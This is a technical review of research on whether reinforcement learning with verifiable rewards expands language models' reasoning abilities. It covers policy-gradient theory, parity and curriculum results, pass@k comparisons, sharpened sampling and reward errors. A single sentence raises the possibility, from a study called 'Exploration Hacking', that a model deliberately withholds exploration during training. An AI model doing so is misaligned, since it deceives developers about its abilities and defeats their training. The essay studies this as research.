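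Suppose the base model handles a ten-step block correctly half the time. Its chance of getting 100 blocks right in a row is about one in 10³⁰. If training first raises its reliability on each block to 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that with this kind of curriculum, the base model needs adequate coverage of only the short blocks, an exponentially weaker requirement than coverage of the full sequence. They call this "coverage expansion". Their proof assumes deterministic models and a current state that summarises everything relevant from earlier steps, whereas a language model can refer back to any earlier token.

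Policy gradients can also find this kind of solution when no one specifies how to divide up the problem. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer (a much simplified version of the network behind language models) that must follow a path through a graph and is rewarded only for its final answer. If the training data contain enough short paths, the model learns to move from one point to the next, and this method also works on longer paths. As the share of short paths approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible, even though the model could still express the same solution. In this setting, more exploration on long paths is not a practical substitute for training on short ones.

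Many reasoning problems have parts that a model could learn from easier problems. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026), a study of the limits of curricula in deductive reasoning, describes a chain of deductions in which a model that can already handle all but the last axiom needs only one more step. A combination lock that gives a signal only at the end has no such parts. A learner that has opened a five-digit lock has learned nothing about the digits of a ten-digit one, so it still has to search for the whole combination.

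## Obstacles that more exploration does not remove

If a trainer solved the search problem, so that every batch contained plenty of correct responses, premise 3 of the popular claim would hold. Training would then amount to ordinary supervised learning from correct examples, and it could still fail wherever supervised learning fails or the reward is wrong.

### Policy gradients as supervised training

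If correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and nothing penalises drift from the base model, a REINFORCE step is the same as a supervised training step on the correct responses the model has just sampled. Wrong responses contribute nothing. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about the policy-gradient loss for models that learn to find paths through a graph.

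For a single prompt, the average update is

∇J = J · E[ ∇ log π(y | x), given that y is correct ]

The expectation is the direction supervised training would take, and multiplying it by J makes the step small when successes are rare. PPO's clipping changes the average gradient somewhat, but subtracting a baseline doesn't, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples.

The equivalence holds for one step at a time. Over a whole run, the two methods differ because reinforcement learning keeps generating new examples. Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes. They first trained the model on ten sample paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs of nodes. Further supervised training on those paths lowered accuracy on new pairs, while training with policy gradients raised it. Wang and colleagues explain that supervised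 training teaches the model to reproduce how often each step occurs in a fixed dataset, whereas with policy gradients the model also learns from correct paths that the dataset lacked.

Exploration matters because it supplies better examples, so more of it won't help with a problem that gradient training can't learn to solve even from correct examples.

In the same experiment, the model trained without a drift penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but it produced fewer and fewer distinct correct paths until only one per pair was left. Continued training then lowered accuracy on new pairs.

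Sampling noise alone can make training favor one correct response over another. Suppose two correct responses each have a probability of 50% and a separate logit. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, whichever response the model samples first rises to 73%, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. The exact gradient is zero, so larger batches slow the drift. Subtracting the average reward stops the drift once every response is correct. Wang and colleagues found that a drift penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

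### Parity is easy to guess and hard to learn

In the noise-free version of the parity problem described earlier, the task is to decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s at a secret set of positions. If the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, the answer for 10110 is "odd", because those positions contain three 1s.

Some problems are hard to learn even when correct answers are easy to find. In the parity problem, a model must learn to predict whether a fixed but unknown subset of the bits in a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. There are only two possible answers, so a blind guess is right half the time, and a checker can grade every answer perfectly. Yet *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) found that ordinary training fails as the strings get longer. The networks were large enough to represent every parity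 function and were trained on correctly labelled examples, but at around 30 bits they made no progress beyond guessing in a reasonable time.

The problem is difficult because a nearly correct set of positions is no better than guessing. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all strings. A network that used only 14 of the 15 secret positions would therefore be right half the time, and nothing would indicate that it was close.

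The gradient reflects this. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for a weight depends on the secret set only through one correlation, between the correct answers and the way the network's output responds to that weight. For d bits there are 2ᵈ possible parity functions, all uncorrelated with each other. The squares of their correlations with any fixed function therefore have a limited sum, which all 2ᵈ of them must share. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to prove that, at any setting of the weights,

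variance of the gradient across secret sets ≤ G²/2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. If G is 1 and d is 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret set has a typical size of at most 0.00003. Distinguishing so small a signal from sampling noise of ordinary size takes on the order of a billion examples. At 100 bits the signal is about 10⁻¹⁵, and rounding errors can hide it. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't escape it unless G grows enormously.

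Training was slow on the plateaus described earlier because successes were rare. Here, half of all attempts succeed from the start and the reward is perfect, but the successes add almost no useful information to the gradient.

This limit applies to a way of learning, since the examples contain the answer. Each example is a linear equation about the secret set. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, needs only about as many examples as there are bits. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that even gradient training can learn parities in polynomial time with small enough batches and carefully constructed starting weights. Developers don't normally construct starting weights for this purpose, so the negative result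 is still relevant to ordinary training.

### Why intermediate steps help

Parity becomes much easier if the model learns to compute it in stages, combining the secret bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one answer remains. With 64 bits and 32 secret positions, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of positions but only 2,016 possible pairs of input bits. If the training data include the result of each stage, the right pair is easy to identify because it matches its label every time. Over 100,000 examples, a wrong pair matches about 50% of the time, typically within about 0.2 percentage points.

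Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any parity in a single gradient update if training provides labels for the intermediate steps and supplies the correct earlier results at each stage. In their experiments with 64-bit strings, a model trained only on final answers did no better than chance. Step labels were not enough when the model had to build on its own early mistakes. It succeeded when it received the correct earlier results, or when a filter blocked later stages until the earlier ones had become informative.

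An outcome reward doesn't provide the step labels, which reveal much about the secret set. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) show in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that pretraining can provide them instead. Their model had to compute the parity of all 50 bits in a string. A quarter of the training examples showed the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still a guess with no intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then quickly raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

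The model had already learned the worked method but used it in only a quarter of its samples. Its worked answers were correct, while its bare answers were right half the time. If p is the share of worked answers, keeping only the correct responses and retraining on them changes the share to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a worked answer in each round. Once worked answers make up more than a third of responses, the model's most likely response is one of them. Starting from 1%, reaching that point takes six rounds. Starting from one in a million, it takes 19, but the trainer needs millions of samples in the early rounds to see any worked answers.

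Tsilivis and colleagues point out that a shallow transformer can represent a one-step computation of parity, but their model never learned it in training, even with reinforcement learning. The model instead came to rely on a longer method that supervised training could teach. If the pretraining data had contained no worked examples, correct guesses alone would not have given it a comparable way to reach the solution.

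### When responses share weights

Responses in a neural network share weights, which can lead training away from the best response even when the gradients are exact. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with policies that have only two weights. Each response has two fixed features, and its logit is their weighted sum.

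One of their examples has three responses. The last column gives their probabilities when the weights start at −3 and −1.2.

| Response | Reward | First feature | Second feature | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 8 | 0 | 1 in 20 million |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.8% |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 99.2% |

The policy can express a solution, since a large positive first weight would make A almost certain. But at the start, the gradient comes almost entirely from the comparison between B and C, which differ only in their second feature. Training therefore raises the second weight, which makes B dominant but hardly changes A's logit, because A's second feature is zero.

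The exact gradient still favours A over B, but by a rapidly shrinking amount. A's probability eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^1.25 after t steps. The sum of these terms is finite, so all future updates together move the first weight only slightly. The reward stays near 8 however long training continues. More sampling can't help because the gradients are already exact.

A second example has four responses with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. With one arrangement of features, training finds the best response from any starting point, given a suitable learning rate. If the features of the second and third responses are swapped, training can get stuck at a reward of 8. The best and second-best responses then lie in opposite directions, so moving from the second-best towards the best first makes the worse responses more common.

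According to Lin and colleagues, a key condition for success is that some weighted sum of the features ranks the responses in the same order as their rewards. Meeting this condition does not guarantee success, because training can still fail on responses A, B and C even though weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce their rewards exactly.

The choice of update matters too. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) reports that the natural policy gradient finds the best response if and only if that response also ranks first in the closest linear fit to the rewards. Both failed examples meet this condition, so the natural gradient would solve them with the same features and the same information about rewards. These small examples do not show how often real networks, which also change their features during training, get stuck in this way.

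### Starting in the right places

Starting runs from varied states removed the local optimum in Bhandari and Russo's chain, but their general theorem also requires the set of policies to be closed under policy improvement. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that good starting states can be useless without this closure.

The example uses the earlier lock with rich observations, in which the learner can't recognise its position. Some of the starting states are decoys, which behave like the real ones except that the final reward is reversed. At a given step, a quarter of the starts are real, a quarter are decoys, and half lead to a random reward of 0 or 1. The right combination earns 1 from real states, 0 from decoys and ½ on average from the rest, so its overall average is ½, the same as for every wrong combination.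 The learner therefore can't learn anything about the combination by starting partway through, and it needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

No policy in their set is optimal in both the real and decoy states. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* left open whether the difficulty would disappear if the set did contain an optimal policy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) shows that it would not. In Li's version of the lock, a run that starts partway through is informative only if the learner also guesses a second sequence of actions. That sequence has no effect on rewards in runs from the normal start. With 40 steps, every informative run requires at least 20 correct binary choices, so a run of random guesses has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of being informative.

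With better starting states, Li's bounds grow more slowly, but still faster than any polynomial. If the starting states cover well every state that could follow any action in any state, the bounds grow exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. For 100 steps, the exponent is proportional to 10 instead of 100. Li's preprint only sketches the proofs of its lower bounds and reports that GPT 5.6 Pro helped produce the results, so independent checking would be valuable.

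Krishnamurthy and colleagues avoid this difficulty by also letting the learner return to an exact state it has seen before. The learner can then try several continuations from that state to work out whether the state is a decoy. Their algorithm needs only polynomially many runs if the environment has few underlying states and the starts cover possible next states well. A language model writing text can return to any partial response, so the lower bounds do not directly apply to it.

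### When the reward favours a false answer

Even a learner that finds and exploits every rewarded response needs the reward to be right. Suppose a checker accepts two answers to a maths problem. One is false and makes up 10% of the model's samples, while the other is true and makes up 0.1%. In 1,000 samples, the checker accepts about 100 copies of the false answer and one of the true answer. In a million samples, it accepts about 100,000 and 1,000, so the false answer still contributes 100 times as much to training.

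The softmax gradient then widens the gap. If we treat all other answers as a single response with its own logit, training with exact gradients raises the acceptance rate from 10.1% towards 100%. When the rate reaches 99%, the model looks almost perfect to a trainer who checks only the reward, but the true answer has fallen from 0.1% of samples to about 0.03%.

A penalty for drifting from the base model prevents this decline but preserves the original ratio of false to true answers. With β = 0.1 in the penalised objective from the previous section, the best policy gives the false answer about 99% of the time and the true one about 1%. If the checker rejected the false answer, the best policy would give the true one about 96% of the time. A trainer could force the model to sample both answers equally often, but a reward of 1 for each would still not favour the true one.

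Training can work with an imperfect checker. In the parity experiment, the final-answer reward accepted half of all bare guesses, yet the worked method spread because it earned more on average. Suppose a checker always accepts a good method and accepts a bad one with probability q. Each round of retraining on accepted responses then multiplies the ratio of good-method to bad-method responses by 1/q. If the good method starts out 100 times rarer, it catches up after about 7 rounds when q is 0.5 and after about 44 when q is 0.9. When q is 1, it never catches up, because the checker accepts both methods every time and retraining no longer favours the good one.

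### Tasks that no reward of a given kind can express

Sometimes the trainer knows exactly what behaviour to encourage, but no reward of the chosen type describes it. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) proves that no Markov reward can capture some tasks. It considers tasks that specify which policies are acceptable and tasks that rank policies or sequences of states and actions.

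A reward that scores each response separately can favour one particular choice, but it can't favour consistency while leaving the choice open. Suppose a model may use either British or American spelling, provided it uses the same one in every response. If always using British spelling and always using American spelling both earn the maximum reward, then either spelling earns the maximum on each prompt. A model that switches between them from one prompt to the next therefore earns the maximum too.

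The same limit applies to some random behaviour. Suppose a model should answer "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time. If p is the probability of "heads", the expected reward is p times the reward for heads plus (1 − p) times the reward for tails. This is linear in p, so either p = 0 or p = 1 is best, or every value of p is equally good, and more exploration cannot make the even mixture the unique optimum.

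A trainer can solve both problems by changing the information used to compute the reward. The reward could depend on a comparison of several responses, or the state could include a record of earlier responses. The difficulty therefore applies to a particular kind of reward and may disappear with a richer one.

### What a failed training run shows

If a model solves new problems after training and the checker is sound, that is strong evidence that its weights can express a solution and that the training procedure can find it. A failed run shows only that this procedure did not succeed from these starting weights with this budget.

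Tsilivis and colleagues report failures of this kind. When they began reinforcement learning too early in pretraining, the parity model sometimes failed to generalise even though its responses grew longer. When they started from a later checkpoint, the same architecture quickly reached 100% accuracy. They also trained small transformers to multiply seven-digit numbers, using examples of which 10% showed the working. None of the three runs learned the worked method, even after 38 GPU hours, and reinforcement learning then failed too. Models learned multiplication quickly when every example showed the working, so the failure does not show that the architecture cannot learn it.

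A trainer who tests only the model's most likely response before reinforcement learning can also miss an ability that the training could bring out. In some of the multiplication runs, that response was almost never correct, while sampled responses were correct about as often as the training examples included step-by-step working.

The record of a failed run can narrow down the cause. If no sampled response ever earned a reward, the run gives almost no evidence about what the model could learn from correct examples. The trainer can test this with supervised training on known solutions. If the model then solves new problems, its weights can support the skill, and the failure came from the search or the reinforcement-learning updates. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, for example, supervised training succeeded where reinforcement learning had stalled.

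If supervised training also fails to teach a skill, some setting of the model's weights may still produce it, as with one-step parity. Worked steps or a different starting point may then help more than further sampling. Showing that no setting of the weights would work requires a separate argument about the architecture. If the reward rises but an independent check shows no improvement, the reward is the first thing to suspect.

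*Exploration Hacking* raises the further possibility that a model may itself withhold exploration during training.

A failed run is stronger evidence that a model can't acquire a skill when the training procedure reliably brings out skills within reach. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% belief that a model could acquire a certain skill. If the procedure succeeds in 80% of cases where the skill is within reach, a failed run lowers that belief to about 17%. If it succeeds in only 20% of those cases, the belief falls only to about 44%. A developer can estimate this success rate by running the same procedure on models with a known hidden skill, such as Roger's password-locked models, but the estimate will be too high if the skill in question is harder to bring out.

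## Experiments on whether training extends what a language model can solve

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may only have become more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let the base model and the trained model attempt the same problems many times. If training only improved reliability, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts, k, grows, whereas the trained model should stay ahead if it learned to solve new problems.

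### Base models that catch up

Much of the current argument is based on a comparison by Yue and colleagues. For maths, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) with versions that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The models they tested on programming and on maths questions about images had already received some instruction training before reinforcement learning began. Most tests allowed between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

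The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US school maths competition, two models with stronger training recipes began nearly 30% ahead and still lost their lead. Programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern.

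Yue and colleagues also tracked Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on 821 others. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
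| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the success rate in one attempt rose by 16 percentage points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which looks like overfitting. But the success rate within 256 attempts fell on the training problems too, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

Early in training, the range of problems a model could solve narrowed only slightly. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms and found that the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the new problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 69.1%. Three of the six solved more than the base model, by at most about five problems. The base model's advantage is therefore common, but reinforcement learning does not always produce it.

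Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the base model found the trained model's responses about as likely as its own more likely responses. Two problems are a small sample, and the result shows only that the responses are of a kind familiar to the base model, because any particular long response is extremely improbable. At a perplexity of 1.2, a given response of 1,000 tokens has a probability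 of about 10⁻⁷⁹.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues counted how many problems each model gained and lost, since the total can stay the same even when a model does both. A problem counts as gained if only the trained model ever solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did. The models got 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark, which is more than in most earlier work.

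| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumbered gains for every model. Some of these changes are luck. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, two separate runs of 4,096 attempts have about a 23% chance of showing a gain and an equal chance of showing a loss, even if the model hasn't changed. But luck produces gains and losses equally often, so it doesn't explain 175 losses against 48 gains.

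The ProRL results matter most because ProRL was meant to show that earlier training had been too limited. The Nvidia team behind it argued that base models catch up mainly in specialised areas where they are already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. Four of the team also co-wrote Wu and colleagues' study, so these counts come partly from ProRL's own researchers. However, the starting model had already learned from the responses of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so it was not purely pretrained.

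In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model for roughly 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average scores rose by 14.7 percentage points in maths and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On some harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They did not compare the starting and trained models at large k.

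Wu and colleagues found that ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model on three families of puzzles, including one type of graph colouring, up to the largest number of attempts they tested. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting model led by 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts.

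It is unclear whether longer training eventually reverses the losses. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of solvable problems and later widens it. Wu and colleagues observed nearly the opposite on two benchmarks, where the range widened partway through training but ended narrower than it began. The scores in Yue and colleagues' table decline without recovering, but 450 training steps may be too few to see a recovery.

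The conclusion also depends on k, the number of attempts. A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will go unsolved in about 97% of tests with 256 attempts, so an apparent gain from training may only mean that the base model had too few attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's comparison of Qwen3-8B with its base model used 64 attempts, which makes this error even more likely.

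A large k can also hide how reliably a model solves problems. Suppose one model solves each problem in 1% of attempts, while another always solves 80% of problems and never solves the rest. With 1,024 attempts, the first scores nearly 100% and the second 80%, even though the second is far more useful to anyone who can't check a thousand answers.

A problem that a model can no longer solve after training may still be solvable with the same architecture. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1's responses. The distilled version outperformed the base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested, but a version trained with reinforcement learning did not. Wu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training more closely, using the same base model and dataset for both. On Minerva, reinforcement learning led by 41%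 to 36% with one attempt, but supervised training led by 67% to 55% with 256.

These comparisons suggest that premise 1 of the popular claim holds for many problems that reinforcement learning fails to solve. The weights can express better solutions, but the model needs a source for them, and in distillation that source is a stronger model that has already found them.

### Getting similar gains without training

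If reinforcement learning mostly favours responses that are already likely under the base model, a better way of sampling from that model might produce the same gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by "sharpening" the base model. They raised the probability of every complete response to the fourth power and rescaled the results to add up to 1. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

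Sharpening acts on the probabilities of complete responses, whereas lowering the temperature changes one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has a probability of 0.4 and one possible continuation, or with B, which has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. Each complete response that starts with B has a probability of 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens, as a temperature of 0.5 does, lowers A's share to 31%, while squaring the probabilities of complete responses raises it to 57%. Sharpening therefore favours a first step that leads to one very likely response over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

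There are too many possible responses to list, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the old or new version according to a rule that compares their probabilities, and repeats the rewriting step ten times before writing the next block. The program uses no reward or correct answers. It generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

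Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 49.6% of 500 maths problems correctly with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with sharpening and 78.5% after GRPO training. On programming problems, it scored 57.3% with sharpening and 53.7% after GRPO training, though that training had used only maths problems. With many attempts at each maths problem, the sharpened model solved about as many as the base model, while the GRPO-trained model solved fewer.

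Lowering the temperature alone raised the maths score to 69.0%, achieving about two-thirds of the gain from training. Comparing against a base model at a high temperature can therefore make reinforcement learning look more impressive than it is. Karan and Du's largest reported advantage over GRPO has the opposite problem. It came from programming tests with Phi-3.5-mini, which GRPO had made worse than its starting point, so almost any reasonable method would have beaten GRPO there.

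*Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster method for sampling from the sharpened distribution. It matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. But on harder problems, sharpening has not reproduced the gains from reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base. On 500 easier maths problems, the method raised accuracy from 71% to 73%, compared with 84% after GRPO. On AIME 2024, it scored 10%, the same as ordinary sampling, while the GRPO-trained model scored 23%.

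Part of this failure may come from the approximation. Across the AIME tests, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and more responses got stuck in repetition. A better sampler might improve the results. The evidence so far supports sharpening as an explanation for much of the improvement on problems where the base model's most likely responses tend to be right, but not for the improvement on AIME.

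### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts and 99.97% within 8,192. The second figure is higher than both scores Wu and colleagues report for 8,192 attempts on AIME 2024, which were 93.3% for ProRL's starting model and 83.3% for ProRL.

Language models can guess a correct answer by chance, even though they don't guess uniformly. A base model that guesses hundreds of different answers has more chances to hit the right number than a trained model that has settled on one. Guessing can therefore make the base model look better when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large.

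Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing in two ways. They first had a base model answer AIME problems without any reasoning, and removed those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. On the 18 remaining problems, the base model still overtook the trained one. They also read the reasoning on the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of its seven problems, and a sixth was unclear. The trained model had at least one for four of its six. These checks show that guessing does not explain every success, but they cover very few problems.

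In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They had another language model judge the reasoning several times and compared the results under strict and lenient voting rules.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. When only the final answer had to be correct, the base model caught up as usual as the number of attempts, k, increased. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be correct. Its advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva. They suggest that the base model could already solve the easier problems or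 had seen them before, and that Minerva's physics problems were too different from the training data.

The weak point of this method is the judge. If a base model reaches the right number by luck 20 times, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of flawed solutions, there is a 64% chance that at least one lucky answer counts as a success. That would raise the base model's score. But the judge may reject sound reasoning because it is brief or badly written, which could lower the score. Repeated judgements correct random errors but not a consistent bias toward one style. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand and acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes.

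They also prove that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely without checking it, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Worked answers became more common in the parity experiment for the same reason. The proof does not show that the model learns to solve problems it could not have sampled before.

The objection about reasoning therefore seriously weakens comparisons on AIME but matters much less for those on programming, where lucky guesses are rare. Not all programming results agree, though. AceReason-Nemotron's developers, cited by Wen and colleagues, reported that their model kept its lead on a programming benchmark at large k. Wu and colleagues, who combined counts from many benchmarks, found that the model's 7-billion-weight version lost twice as many problems as it gained.

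### Gains that teach the model nothing new

Accuracy may rise because a model formats its answers better rather than because it solves problems better. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) attributes most of the gain from a short training run to formatting. When the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy under a lenient rule on answer format rose from 30% to 41%, which they interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning. Researchers who accept only correctly formatted answers could confuse the two effects.

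Random rewards give an even more striking warning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that some models improved even when the rewards had nothing to do with whether their answers were right. If a reward r is independent of the response y, then

E[ r ∇ log π(y | x) ] = E[r] · E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] = 0

because the second average is always zero over the policy's own samples. Plain REINFORCE would therefore have no tendency to improve. A consistent gain must come from some other part of the training, such as PPO's clipping, which changes the average update.

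Training that favours common answers can raise accuracy without any information about which answers are right. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. Training that makes the most common answer more common raises accuracy from 40% towards 100%. The same training would lower accuracy on problems where the most common answer is wrong. Random rewards are therefore a useful control, because only improvement beyond what they produce is good evidence that the model learned from the real reward.

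Contamination can have a similar effect. If the pretraining data included a benchmark's solutions, the base model may recall them after enough attempts, and reinforcement learning may only make that recall more reliable. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether this had happened on the easier benchmarks, because Qwen2.5's training data are not public. They place more weight on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's data were collected. Contamination makes the base model seem already able to reason its way to the answer, so it can hide a real gain in reasoning as well as create a false one.

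### Long tasks

Most of these experiments use problems that a base model has a reasonable chance of solving, but the results can be very different for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). With 1,024 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it completes the task in about 82% of attempts.

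Rewarding only complete solutions to the 20-step task would rarely produce this improvement, but the model solves a five-step task of the same kind once in 32 attempts, which is frequent enough for training. If the steps are similar, the skill carries over to the longer task, as in the curriculum results discussed earlier. Reinforcement learning can then make it practical to solve a task that the base model would not have solved in any feasible number of samples.

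Whether the base model catches up therefore depends on the length of the task. At 80% reliability per step, it completes a 20-step task about once in 87 attempts and has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. At 60 steps, that chance falls to 0.04%. Training could therefore appear to add nothing on a benchmark of short problems but a great deal on one of long problems built from the same steps.

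Sharpening can sometimes solve long tasks too. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the correct choice has a probability of 0.5 and five wrong choices have 0.1 each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 makes each step about 99.2% reliable and the whole task 85% reliable, without any training. But if the correct choice has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong choice has 0.6, the same sharpening lowers the chance of choosing correctly at each step from 40% to 16%. Training with a reward can correct the model's preference in that case.

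The same reasoning applies to combining different skills. Suppose a model can carry out operations f and g with 90% reliability each, but tries applying one to the result of the other only once in 1,000 attempts. It solves the combined problem less than once in 1,000 attempts. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and nine co-authors argue that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. A strong test of this idea is to train on combinations of two operations and test on combinations of three, because improvement on the longer combinations cannot come from memorising the training answers.

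The earlier theoretical result on graph paths shows that training can work this way if the model already produces the individual steps often enough to learn from them.

Wen and colleagues looked separately at the training questions that a large model, Qwen2.5-32B, had initially failed in all 64 attempts. During training, correct answers to these questions slowly became more common, and so did sound reasoning among the correct answers. The model improved from a low success rate, but not necessarily a negligible one, since 64 failures can be bad luck. Because the model trained on these questions, some of the improvement may not carry over to others.

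In the terms defined earlier, a 20-step task with 50% reliability per step is expressible before training but not sampleable within any ordinary budget. Training on shorter tasks makes it sampleable. In that sense the ability to complete the task is new, even though the model could already do each step some of the time, and predictions of what a model will be able to do should count it as new. An account of where the skill came from can still reasonably say that pretraining supplied the parts.

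The long-task argument supports the popular claim only when the model can learn the steps separately. If one essential step has a one-in-a-billion chance of success and can't be learned from easier problems, finding a solution to the whole task remains impractical even if the model performs the other 19 steps perfectly.

### Can pretraining trap a model?

One explanation for the limited gains is that pretraining leaves the model in a kind of local optimum. Learning to predict human text gives it strong habits, which reinforcement learning may be unable to change much. Yue and colleagues describe these habits as both helpful and restrictive. Without them, a model would produce random text and never receive a reward. But a response that departs from them is usually nonsense and gets a low reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already does.

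Wen and colleagues use a similar idea to explain a result from DeepSeek, where reinforcement learning applied directly to a 32-billion-weight base model worked poorly but distillation into the same model worked well. They suggest that the base model reasoned soundly too rarely and reached right answers through flawed reasoning too often, and that training therefore settled on a poor solution.

However, "local optimum" may be the wrong term. Pretraining minimises the error in predicting the next token, whereas reinforcement learning maximises expected reward. A model that no small change would improve on the first objective can usually be improved by small changes on the second. Real local optima are still possible because responses share weights, but poor coverage would look much the same, since in both cases the reward stops rising even though better solutions exist.

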